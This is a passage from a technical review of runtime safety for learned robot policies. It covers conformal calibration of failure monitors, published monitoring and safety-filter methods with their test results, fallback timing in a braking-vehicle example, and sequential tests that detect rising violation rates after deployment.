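and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a 5% error rate, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score recorded. With fewer runs, k exceeds N, and no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. Ten runs can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%, but nothing lower.

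The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over new runs. A monitor calibrated on one particular set of 99 runs may have a higher rate, and for about one set in twenty the rate is above 9%.

Most robot monitors use only successful runs for calibration, because failures are rare and can break things. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

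### Calibrating on failures

To limit missed failures, the engineer can instead collect runs that ended in a violation, record each run's score some time before the violation, and set a threshold that nearly all of those scores would have crossed. Feldman and colleagues did this for simulated flight tests in which the aircraft's sideways acceleration had to stay below 0.5 g and the alarm had to come 0.25 s before a violation. They did not test a copied policy, because the simulated pilot applied the same rudder inputs each time while the aircraft's characteristics varied at random.

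The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead from its last three measurements. It then compares how far this prediction is from the nearest unsafe example and from the nearest safe one. Feldman and colleagues calibrated it on 50 unsafe flights, repeated the calibration with 10 separate datasets, and tested on 500 flights. The measured rate of missed alerts stayed below the chosen limit.

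A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, separated safe flights from unsafe ones better than the nearest-neighbour score. The current acceleration did worse than either. When the constraint is known and measurable, predicting the constrained quantity directly therefore seems a good starting point. The more general nearest-neighbour score is for constraints that are hard to calculate during a flight, such as limits that depend on a structural analysis.

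The difficulty is getting enough failures. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% takes 99 failures, which requires about 19,800 runs if the policy violates its constraint in 0.5% of them. A simulator can easily produce that many runs, but the guarantee requires future failures to be exchangeable with the simulated ones. Failures that engineers provoke by moving objects may differ greatly from those that a new environment causes.

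### Monitors for copied robot policies

The recent monitors below mostly predict task failure, so they have the same problem as the stress tests. A run can fail without violating the constraint, or succeed and still be unsafe.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which monitors both the novelty of the robot's observations and the uncertainty of the policy's actions. It measures novelty by training one small network to reproduce the output of another, random network on observations from successful runs. The two networks agree on familiar observations and tend to disagree on new ones. It measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences from the policy and calculating how widely they scatter. Entropy works better than variance here because variance is high when a robot may go left or right around an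 obstacle, even though each option can be precise. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both are too high.

Römer and colleagues tested sorting, stacking and pushing blocks in simulation, and folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots. They changed the size of the blocks, the position of the targets, the rope's starting shape or the chair's starting pose. The threshold with the best overall score, which the guarantee doesn't cover, detected 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. A threshold of the kind the guarantee covers detected 72% of failures and raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs.

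Requiring both scores to be high was important for avoiding false alarms. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, with the same kind of guaranteed threshold, FIPER detected 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successful runs. Policies often cope with things they have not encountered before, and an older novelty method that Römer and colleagues tested for comparison flagged 76% of successful runs.

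*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) handles harmless novelty differently, with a monitor called FIDeL. FIDeL compares small patches of the camera image with the same stage of the recorded demonstrations. When too many patches look unusual, it sends a vision-language model the image, a matching image from a demonstration and a map of the unusual areas. The model then classifies the difference as harmless, such as a person walking past in the background, or as a reason to stop the robot, such as a spilled cup.

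The test used recordings of real robots doing ten household and industrial tasks under human control and a soldering task under a learned policy. FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and ignored 74.8% of the others. Because these rates are for single images, they can't be compared directly with rates for whole runs. A long run contains hundreds of images, so flagging a quarter of the harmless ones would probably interrupt most runs unless the robot waited for several alarms in a row.

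*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) relies on inconsistency alone. Its policies plan a sequence of actions at every step, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. The monitor's score is the average squared difference between the two plans where they overlap. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the monitor detected 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs. It detected only half of the failures at folding a towel, because cloth varies so much that the policy keeps revising its plan even when nothing is wrong.

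These detection results come from undisturbed runs. Zheng and colleagues disturbed the robot in other tests, but those measured whether it could recover. The detection rates are also based on few failures. In the task of putting a hammer in a drawer, the policy failed in nine of 20 runs. The monitor detected all nine failures, but with so small a sample, it could still miss up to 28% of such failures, at 95% confidence.

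Zheng and colleagues set their threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the scores of single video frames, pooled over ten calibration runs. This doesn't limit the share of runs with a false alarm. At 30 frames a second, a 30-second run has 900 frames, and if each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 59% of runs would have at least one. Frames in the same run are far from independent, which may be why the measured rate was only 2%. When they allowed 5% of calibration frames to exceed the threshold, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm fell from 95% to 51%, about the level of guessing.

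Inconsistency can also be nearly useless as a signal. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) trained five copies of a policy and measured how much their proposed actions differed. This disagreement identified unsafe states barely better than chance, because the copies tended to propose the same wrong action.

TAIL-Safe instead learns to forecast from failures. Ahmed and Begum built a visual copy of the robot's workspace from about 100 photographs and ran the policy there about 500 times per task, moving the objects and adding noise to provoke failures. About 40% of the runs failed. From these runs, a network learned to estimate the lowest safety score the robot would later reach if it took the proposed action. The score combines how well the camera can see the object, how familiar the image is and how good the grasp would be.

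On a candy-picking task, the monitor gave 0.41 s of warning on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.58% and a miss rate of 0.84%. These rates appear to be per state. Ahmed and Begum also used the system on a real robot arm for two tasks, with objects moved by up to 5 cm or turned by up to 30 degrees. They claim only empirical assurance within those limits and found the forecast unreliable beyond them. The simulation also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

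A forecasting network can also learn from whole runs labelled only as successes or failures. This is difficult because most of a failed run looks normal. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, and to raise scores after the sharpest rise within the failed run. This lets the network locate the moment of failure without anyone marking it.

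Park and colleagues also tested five novelty methods on simulated tasks that were not in the monitors' training data. Four of the methods had a balanced accuracy between 49% and 55%, and the fifth had 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Everything in a new task is novel, so novelty is a weak predictor of failure there.

SAFECAST, by Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), addresses changed conditions. Like the earlier method SAFE, it learns a forecast from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, but its training and calibration data also include runs with added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. The tests used two policies in simulation and two on a real robot arm, under further changes such as different lighting and starting positions.

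Rajaprakash and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE for all four policies. But for one of the two real-robot policies, it scored only 0.54, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73 because the policy failed in about 58% of the test runs. For the other, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

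*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for surgical robots that looks for unusual changes between images. The monitor learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should show a few steps later, given the recent images and the robot's commands. It can therefore detect a needle slipping from the gripper even if each image looks ordinary on its own. The tests covered four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt with a real surgical robot.

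Huang and colleagues tested their detector on 90 failures that occurred naturally and 230 that they caused, for example by covering the view with simulated blood, freezing the camera or moving the tissue. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. The averages over four training runs were 93.4% and 4.7%.

| Monitor | Detection tested under changed conditions | Tested on real robots | Detected | False alarms |
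|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | Yes | 2 of 5 tasks | 72%, or 91% without the guarantee | 16%, or 35% |
| FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues | Partly, with objects and people added to scenes | Yes, on recordings | 85.8% of images | 25.2% of images |
| Rewind-IL, Zheng and colleagues | No, in the main tests | 6 tasks | 92% | 2% |
| SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues | Yes | 2 of 4 policies | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 on the real robot | Included in F1 |
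| TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum | Yes, within 5 cm and 30 degrees | 2 tasks, scored on task success | 99.2%, apparently of states | 1.6%, apparently of states |
| Surgical monitor, Huang and colleagues | Yes, with deliberate disturbances | 2 of 4 tasks | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The rates are not a ranking, because the tasks, failures and methods of counting all differ.

### How early the alarm comes

The surgical monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.98 s after a failure began. An alarm this late could still prevent harm if the robot has dropped a needle but not yet touched anything with it. If the failure is itself a violation, such as pulling tissue too hard, the alarm comes too late. FIPER's alarms came on average 30% of the way through a run's maximum length, or 47% with the guaranteed threshold. These figures don't show how much time was left before the failure.

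Even a real warning time must be compared with the time a fallback needs. The vehicle at 10 m/s on the wet road must start braking 12.5 m before the line, or 1.25 s away at constant speed. With 0.41 s of warning, as in TAIL-Safe's tests, it would have only 4.1 m left and would cross the line at 8.2 m/s. That warning may be long enough for a slow robot arm that can stop within a few centimetres.

Earlier alarms tend to be less accurate, and one raised at the first step is useless. A monitor that waits until the end of the run can judge the outcome almost perfectly, so Römer and colleagues propose a measure that gives less credit for a detected failure the later the alarm comes. For verifying a constraint, it may be more useful to fix the time that the fallback needs and count any alarm that leaves less time as a miss, as Feldman and colleagues did with 0.25 s.

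### What a changed environment does to the guarantee

Conformal prediction works because the new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. A changed environment can make some ranks much more likely than others. Suppose the 99 calibration runs were in daylight and the new runs are at dusk. If dusk makes every image look less familiar, every new run may score higher than all 99 calibration runs. The false-alarm rate is then 100% instead of 5%, even if the policy drives well at dusk.

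The FIPER results show a milder version of this problem. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, but the guaranteed threshold produced false alarms in 16% of successful runs. This may be because the calibration runs came from ordinary conditions, while many test runs did not. The excess could also come from using the same runs for training and calibration, which the theorem doesn't strictly allow, or from having only ten calibration runs for each real task.

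One remedy is to include the expected changes in the calibration data, as SAFECAST does. This improved its results, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary change. For the guarantee to hold, the calibration runs would need the same mixture of clutter, lighting and rewording as deployment.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead make the threshold more cautious, for monitors that check temporal-logic rules. The monitor predicts the rest of the run and calculates the rule's robustness margin from it. Using calibration runs, the engineer finds a number C that the prediction error (the predicted margin minus the actual one) rarely exceeds. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted margin is below C. To allow for a changed environment, the engineer also supplies a limit on the statistical distance between calibration and deployment,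 and sets C to a larger error from the calibration runs.

If the limit is on the total variation distance d, the required rank becomes

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε + d)⌉

With 99 runs and ε = 5%, the cost in caution looks like this, using invented prediction errors for the braking vehicle:

| Allowed distance d | Rank of the error used | Alarm when the predicted margin is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th of 99 | 0.3 m |
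| 0.02 | 97th | 0.5 m |
| 0.04 | 99th | 0.9 m |
| 0.05 | None | Always |

On the dry road the policy stops 0.75 m before the line. With d = 0.04, the monitor would raise an alarm on every ordinary stop, even if its prediction were accurate. With d = 0.05, no finite threshold is enough. This correction suits rare faults better than a constant change in grip, as it does with test results.

The calibration runs for this method include violations as well as successes, so the guarantee does cover missed violations. For a prediction made at a fixed point in the run, at most 5% of runs have a margin more than C below the prediction, so at most 5% end in a violation without an alarm. But if only 0.5% of all runs violate the constraint, a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets that limit. A useful guarantee would need an ε well below 0.5%, and with ε = 0.1% and d = 0.05%, the method would need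 at least 1,999 calibration runs.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a policy would violate its constraint in 5 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor detects 90% of coming violations but raises false alarms in 5% of the other runs. On average, the monitor raises 4.5 correct alarms (0.9 × 5) and 49.75 false ones (0.05 × 995), so about one alarm in twelve is correct. An operator who stops the robot at every alarm will usually stop it unnecessarily, and may well start to ignore the alarms.

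Better detection barely changes this, because even perfect detection would add only half an alarm. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, there would be about 9.5 alarms, and nearly half would be real. About 16% of alarms would be real with the surgical monitor's main figures (95.6% detection, 2.5% false alarms), and 1.3% with FIPER's (91% and 35%).

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the policy fails. If the environment changes so that half of all runs would violate the constraint, the monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms raises 475 alarms in 1,000 runs, and 95% of them are real. Robot studies often test monitors on policies with failure rates this high, so the alarms look more trustworthy than they would for a policy that rarely fails. The calculation assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay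 the same after the change, which is doubtful for the reasons above. A jump from 54 alarms to 475 would itself be evidence that something had changed, and tests that pool many runs can detect such a jump.

In the original example, about 946 runs have no alarm, and an average of 0.5 of them contain a violation. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of a violation from 1 in 200 before the run to about 1 in 1,900.

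## Correcting unsafe actions and falling back

An alarm prevents a violation only if it changes what the machine does next. A safety filter, also called a shield, makes that change automatically. It checks each action the policy chooses before the machine carries it out.

### What the filter checks

The filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to, then checks whether the system could stay safe from there, for example by braking to a stop before the line. It allows the action if so and replaces it otherwise.

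A filter that checked only the next state would not be enough. At 10 m/s and ten decisions a second, a vehicle travels one metre per decision, so the filter would let it coast to within a metre of the line, where no brakes could stop it in time.

The replacement can be a fallback, such as full braking, or the safe action closest to the one the policy wanted:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over actions u that satisfy the safety condition

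For the braking vehicle, the condition could come from the earlier barrier function, h = d − v²/8, with k = 1 per second. Suppose the vehicle is 15 m from the line at 10 m/s and the policy chooses to coast. Then h = 2.5, and the condition requires a deceleration of at least 3 m/s², so the nearest-action filter brakes at exactly 3 m/s². A filter that switches to full braking would let the vehicle coast until it was 12.5 m from the line. The nearest-action filter starts braking at 22.5 m, but more gently.

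### Why the policy drops out of the proof

Control engineers have used a version of this idea, called the Simplex arrangement, since the 1990s. It combines an untrusted controller that does the job well, a simple verified controller, and a switch that keeps the untrusted one running only while the verified one could still take over safely. For the braking vehicle, the untrusted controller is the cloned policy, the verified one brakes fully, and the switch compares the distance left with the stopping distance.

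The safety argument works by induction. Suppose the filter has a plan that it has verified to the end, such as a full stop. At the next step, it tries to verify a new plan: the policy's proposed action followed by a stop. If verification succeeds, the machine carries out the action and the filter keeps the new plan. If it fails, the machine continues with the old plan, which is still safe.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the policy chooses its actions. It holds for a network with millions of parameters, for a retrained version, and even for random actions. The verifier can therefore check a short braking rule instead of the network, but several other things must be true:

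- **Dynamics.** The road must provide at least the deceleration that the filter assumes.
- **Sensing.** If the range sensor reads 1 m too long, a filter that means to brake at 12.5 m actually brakes at 11.5 m. On the wet road, the vehicle then crosses the line at 2.8 m/s. If engineers know that the error is at most 1 m, they can set the filter to brake at a reading of 13.5 m.
- **The constraint.** Like a proof, a filter can enforce the wrong line.
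- **Start and timing.** The fallback must work from the starting state, and the filter must finish each check before the next action is due.

The proof also says nothing about whether the policy does its job. A filter that never lets the vehicle move is perfectly safe.

### One braking filter on two roads

Suppose the filter assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s². On the dry road it never intervenes, because the policy brakes 7 m before the line and the filter would not brake until 6.25 m. On the wet road, the filter first detects a problem 5.5 m before the line, when the vehicle is travelling at 9.4 m/s. It then commands full braking, but the policy is already braking fully, so the vehicle crosses the line at 6.6 m/s, as it would without a filter.

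A filter set for a deceleration of 4 m/s² starts braking 12.5 m before the line, and the vehicle stops at the line even in the wet. But it also intervenes on every run on a dry road. A vehicle that slows just enough to satisfy this filter takes 2.5 s to cover the last 12.5 m, compared with about 1.9 s for the latest safe braking on a dry road. For the earlier fleet, which makes 10,000 stops a day, the difference adds up to about 1.7 hours a day.

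The filter could avoid most of this cost by assuming 4 m/s² at first and relaxing to 8 after a brake test.

### Filters that adapt to hidden dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed a filter that estimates the dynamics as it goes. It is meant for robots whose friction, mass or other physical properties may change from run to run without the robot observing them directly. The filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

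predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The functions g stay fixed, and the filter fits the weights b to recent motion by least squares. This is quick enough to repeat during a run. One weight might represent how much speed the braking vehicle loses per unit of brake pressure.

When the robot is close to a hazard, the filter samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It subtracts a margin for prediction error, and uses a form of conformal prediction to adjust that margin as new errors come in. If any actions still look safe, it picks at random from the best of them. Otherwise it takes the least unsafe one.

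If the prediction error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee is

long-run share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

Here ε̄ is in effect the share of steps at which the filter finds no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. Even with ε̄ = 0, the limit is 2%, which allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000, so the constraint is soft.

The filter usually predicts only one or two steps ahead. If the braking vehicle's filter measured safety by distance to the line alone, it would let the vehicle coast until about 2 m before the line, when no safe action would be left. The safety score would have to include the stopping distance to avoid this, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that ε̄ is small.

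The tests used policies trained by reinforcement learning on eight simulated navigation tasks. Kwon and colleagues varied the physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 during training, then tested on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with extra obstacles. The filter, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though they received the true parameters. The close-range check ran 7% to 29% of the time, and episodes took about 5% to 45% longer to compute.

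### Filters that accept a new constraint

The dynamics may stay the same while the constraint changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the constraint with a picture of what must not happen, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table.

The filter uses a world model, a network that turns camera images into a compact state z and predicts how actions change it. A second network measures how similar z is to the forbidden image. From this, the filter learns a value V, which is the smallest safety margin the system would reach in future even if it did its best to stay safe. Leaving out a discount factor, V satisfies

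V(z) = min{ margin(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

If V is below the threshold, failure is unavoidable, so the threshold marks the edge of the backward reachable tube. The filter passes an action only if V for the predicted next state is above the threshold. Otherwise, a learned fallback policy takes over. During training, any image in the world model's dataset can be the forbidden one, so the user can change the constraint later without retraining.

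Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction. In the simulated test, where a car had to avoid a circular region, they chose it to recognise 99.5% of states that count as similar to the forbidden image. But the fallback policy stayed safe in only 92.4% of runs that started from states where a safe path existed. The calibration covers only the similarity measure, so errors in the learned value or the fallback policy can still cause violations.

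A filter trained for one fixed region in the centre of the map scored 90.8%, so flexibility did not seem to reduce safety much. A version with direct access to the car's position scored 98.8%, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from working with images.

A person steered a real robot arm to sweep objects across a table with a brush while the filter corrected the movements. The filter recognised a forbidden region between two others, while three fixed filters all missed it. However, Agrawal and colleagues claim only that the filter adapts to images the world model saw in training. Adapting to a picture of an entirely new hazard would require new data.

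### Falling back on a cautious policy

Stopping is often a poor fallback because it leaves the task unfinished. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a complete but cautious policy, called the prior, as the fallback. Its method, SOOPER, lets a new policy learn on the real system and switches to the prior before the cost can exceed a budget.

At step t, the new policy stays in control while

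cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < budget

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. The estimate adds a penalty wherever the learned dynamics are uncertain. Suppose the budget is 1 and the run has already cost 0.6. If the discounted future cost is 0.3, the action goes ahead. If it is 0.5, the prior takes over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the prior policy meets the constraint under every plausible model of the dynamics, and that the real dynamics are among those models. It also assumes known limits on how quickly the dynamics and costs change. In practice, the uncertainty is estimated from the disagreement among a group of neural networks, so the guarantee depends on how well that disagreement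 reflects the real error.

One test of SOOPER used a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a target. The prior policy came from a simulator, so the dynamics changed when it moved to the real car. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward and kept within the cost limit throughout.

The untrusted policy was trained with reinforcement learning, but the safety argument would also allow a cloned policy in that role. If the clone served as the prior instead, someone would have to show that it keeps the constraint under every plausible model, which is the problem the filter was supposed to avoid.

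| Filter | What can change | What the theory limits | What it relies on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shield, Kwon and colleagues | Friction, mass and other hidden properties | Long-run share of unsafe steps | Calibrated prediction errors and an available safe action | Simulation only |
| AnySafe, Agrawal and colleagues | The constraint | Share of failure-like states missed by the similarity measure | An accurate learned value and familiar images | 92.4% safe in simulation, and a real arm |
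| SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues | The dynamics, within a plausible set | Expected discounted cost | A prior that is safe under every plausible model | Simulation and a real race car |

### When a correction confuses the policy

A filter can push a cloned policy into situations that its demonstrations don't cover. In the braking example, every expert was travelling at 10 m/s at the 7 m mark. With the 4 m/s² filter on the dry road, the vehicle has already slowed to 7.5 m/s at that point. The policy still brakes fully at 7 m, so the vehicle stops 3.5 m short of the line. No demonstration shows what to do from there, so the vehicle may stay put.

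*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with diffusion policies on a real robot arm. The robot had to put red blocks into a box while a person removed green ones from the same table. A standard filter based on a barrier function steered the arm away from the person, often into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. The policy struggled to recover, and the robot completed the task in only 43% of runs.

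The PACS filter changes the arm's speed but not its path. It joins the policy's next few actions into a smooth trajectory and plans a stop along it. It then calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be before the arm stops. If the two regions could meet while the arm is still moving, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. With this filter, the robot completed the sorting task in 80% of runs.

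The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speed, so slowing down should not produce unfamiliar inputs. A policy that also observed speed might make errors when slowed.

Across four combinations of task and policy, the unfiltered robot succeeded in 79% of runs on average but violated the safety constraint in every one. With PACS it succeeded in 80% and had no violations. Having no violations in 30 runs per combination would, alone, only show with 95% confidence that each combination's violation rate is below about 9.5%. The reachability proof supports a stronger claim, but it assumes limits on sensor error, on how far the arm strays from its path, and on how fast people move.

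In simulation, the policies succeeded in 91% of runs with the robot's usual controller and no filter. Converting their actions into PACS trajectories lowered this to 70%, even with the safety checks switched off. Turning the checks on made little further difference, with success rates of 69% and 72% under two safety rules. With the barrier-function filter, the policies succeeded in only 4% of runs.

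PACS is designed for moving obstacles. If someone leaves a cup in the robot's path, slowing down won't get the arm around it. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around stationary obstacles to future work.

### Choosing a different action from the same policy

Many robot policies can produce several good actions for the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. A filter can search these actions for one that is both safe and similar to the demonstrations.

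The simplest way to correct an unsafe action is to keep drawing actions from the policy until one is safe. If only 1 in 1,000 is safe, this takes about 1,000 draws on average, which may be too slow. Moving the unsafe action to the nearest safe one is faster, but the result may be an action the policy would almost never take. A third approach, gradient guidance, steers the action while the policy is still generating it. This can fail when the policy could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, because the average of the two paths may go straight through it.

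Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, combine redrawing with moving to the nearest safe action. Their method is for flow-matching policies, which gradually turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. It moves an unsafe draw to the nearest safe point, adds some noise back, and runs the policy again from there. It repeats this until the policy itself produces a safe action. The restart point is

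n = k/(k + δ)

where n = 0 is pure noise and n = 1 is a finished action. Here δ is the distance the draw had to move, and k is a setting. A small correction therefore needs little new noise, while a large one gives the policy a chance to pick another route.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to take a cube from a shelf, with obstacles that were absent from its training. The table shows the results for 150 tasks.

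| Method | Completed safely | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Up to 100 redraws | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Nearest safe action | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% |

CS-Pi outperformed the nearest-safe-action method mostly by completing more tasks, since both rarely collided. Gradient guidance collided least but usually failed to reach the cube. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 runs and the nearest-safe-action method in 8 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

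The method has no proof that its loop converges. If the loop reaches its limit on attempts, the method falls back on the nearest safe action. It also checks only the current sequence of actions. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover if the policy commits to a sequence that is safe now but has no safe continuation.

### Staying near the demonstrations

Keeping a policy in familiar states also requires looking ahead, because a sequence of familiar actions can lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022, *Lyapunov Density Models*).

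Suppose a filter accepts any action whose density in the training data (a measure of how common it is) is at least 0.1. Action A has a density of 0.3, but the best action available afterwards has a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.2, and the system can then stay at or above 0.15 indefinitely. A filter that checks only the current density accepts both. A Lyapunov density model scores each action by the lowest density on the best path that follows, so A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.15, and a filter that uses these scores accepts only B.

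This calculation is the same as for the backward reachable tube, with unfamiliar states replacing the failure set. If the model is exact, the system can stay near its data indefinitely. Kang and colleagues used a learned version to constrain a planner for a simulated hopping robot. The robot fell with a loose threshold, reached its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

The guarantee concerns familiarity, not a physical constraint. It also assumes that the system still behaves as it did in the training data, so a model learned on the dry road would not stop the 7 m policy in the rain.

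Engineers can instead include the filter in training, so that the policy learns to act in the states that corrections lead to. Geiger and Straehle did this for driving in 2022 with fail-safe adversarial generative imitation learning. They proved that the imitation error then grows at most in proportion to the length of a run, whereas it can grow with the square of the length if the filter is added only after training. But if the filter's assumption later changes from 8 to 4 m/s², the filter will intervene in new places, and the policy may again end up in unfamiliar states.

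### When no safe fallback is left

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s on the wet road, 10 m from the line, is already inside the backward reachable tube, so no filter can keep it from crossing the line and violating the constraint. Full braking still limits the harm by reducing the crossing speed from 10 to 4.5 m/s.

The alarm must therefore come before the vehicle enters the tube, with enough time for the fallback to take effect. If the handover takes τ seconds, during which the vehicle keeps its speed, the latest distance for an alarm is

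d = v²/(2a) + vτ

On the wet road at 10 m/s, this gives 12.5 m for an immediate response and 17.5 m for a half-second delay. If a person needs two seconds to take over, the alarm must come 32.5 m before the line.

The fallback must also suit the situation. A robot arm can usually hold still, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. Even where stopping is possible, it may break another constraint.

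Suppose a car is following 10 m behind the braking vehicle on the wet road, also at 10 m/s. Its driver starts to brake 1.5 s after the vehicle does, at 4 m/s². The car needs 27.5 m to stop, so the vehicle must take at least 17.5 m to stop if it is to avoid being hit. If the vehicle starts braking at least 17.5 m before the line, it can avoid both crossing the line and being hit. If it starts between 12.5 and 17.5 m before the line, it can avoid either one, but not both. A filter that checks the two constraints separately would find a safe action for each, even though no single action satisfies both.

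## Deciding when the check has expired and repeating it

Evidence about a policy can go out of date even if the policy stays the same, for example when tyres wear, a city resurfaces its crossings, or other drivers change their habits. Monitors and safety filters deal with one run at a time. To find out whether a policy still meets the limit they verified before deployment, engineers have to look at many deployment runs together, counting each as another trial.

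### Testing the violation rate after every run

Suppose engineers verified that the braking policy violates its constraint in at most 1% of stops. Each month they recheck that limit on the month's stops, using a standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is exactly 1%. Over 20 months at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with up to 1,000 simulated yes-or-no outcomes and a standard bound with a 10% error rate. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time. When they kept recalculating it, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

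Dividing a 5% allowance among the tests keeps the total within 5%, but the shares shrink so fast that a real rise becomes hard to detect in later tests. If each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth may use 0.005%. With a slower division that Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried, the tenth may use 0.03%.

A running score avoids the problem. To test a limit of 1% against a rate of 3%, the engineers start the score at 1 and update it after every stop:

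- after a violation, multiply by 0.03/0.01 = 3
- after a clean run, multiply by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98

The engineers raise an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. At lower rates it shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, a score that never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the policy's whole service life, however often the engineers check the score.

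Three violations in the first 17 stops are enough for an alarm. Later on, about 54 clean stops cancel out one violation. If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per stop. Dividing ln 20 by this gives about 228 stops and seven violations. The true average is nearer 258 stops and between seven and eight violations, because the score can only cross 20 by tripling and usually overshoots it.

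The next table repeats the simple calculation for other cases, with multipliers fitted to each. The calculation leaves out the overshoot, so real delays are somewhat longer.

| Verified limit | New violation rate | Runs before an alarm | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 765 | 15 |
| 1% | 3% | 228 | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 21 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,308 | 7 |

Small rises in risk take longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a general result of this kind, in which the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the rise. A stricter limit spreads the violations needed for detection over more runs but doesn't reduce their number, as the last row shows.

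The score also falls when nothing is wrong. After 1,000 stops at a rate of 1%, it is typically around 0.0001, and detecting a rise to 3% would then take more than 900 further stops. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every run and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then a minimum average time before a false alarm, instead of a limit on the probability of ever having one. With an alarm level of 10,000, that average time is at least 10,000 stops, and detecting a rise to 3% takes up to about 730 stops on average, whenever the rise happens.

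Their main method doesn't require anyone to guess the new rate. It calculates an upper bound U on the average loss from data collected before deployment, and a lower bound L on the average loss since. L remains valid however often someone checks it. The alarm condition is

L > U + ε

where ε is the rise that the users will tolerate. The loss can be any score between 0 and 1, and the environment may keep drifting. However, when it drifts, the method tracks the average since deployment began, which can hide a recent rise. If a policy has a violation rate of 0.5% for 1,000 runs and 5% for the next 100, the average over all 1,100 is still only 0.9%.

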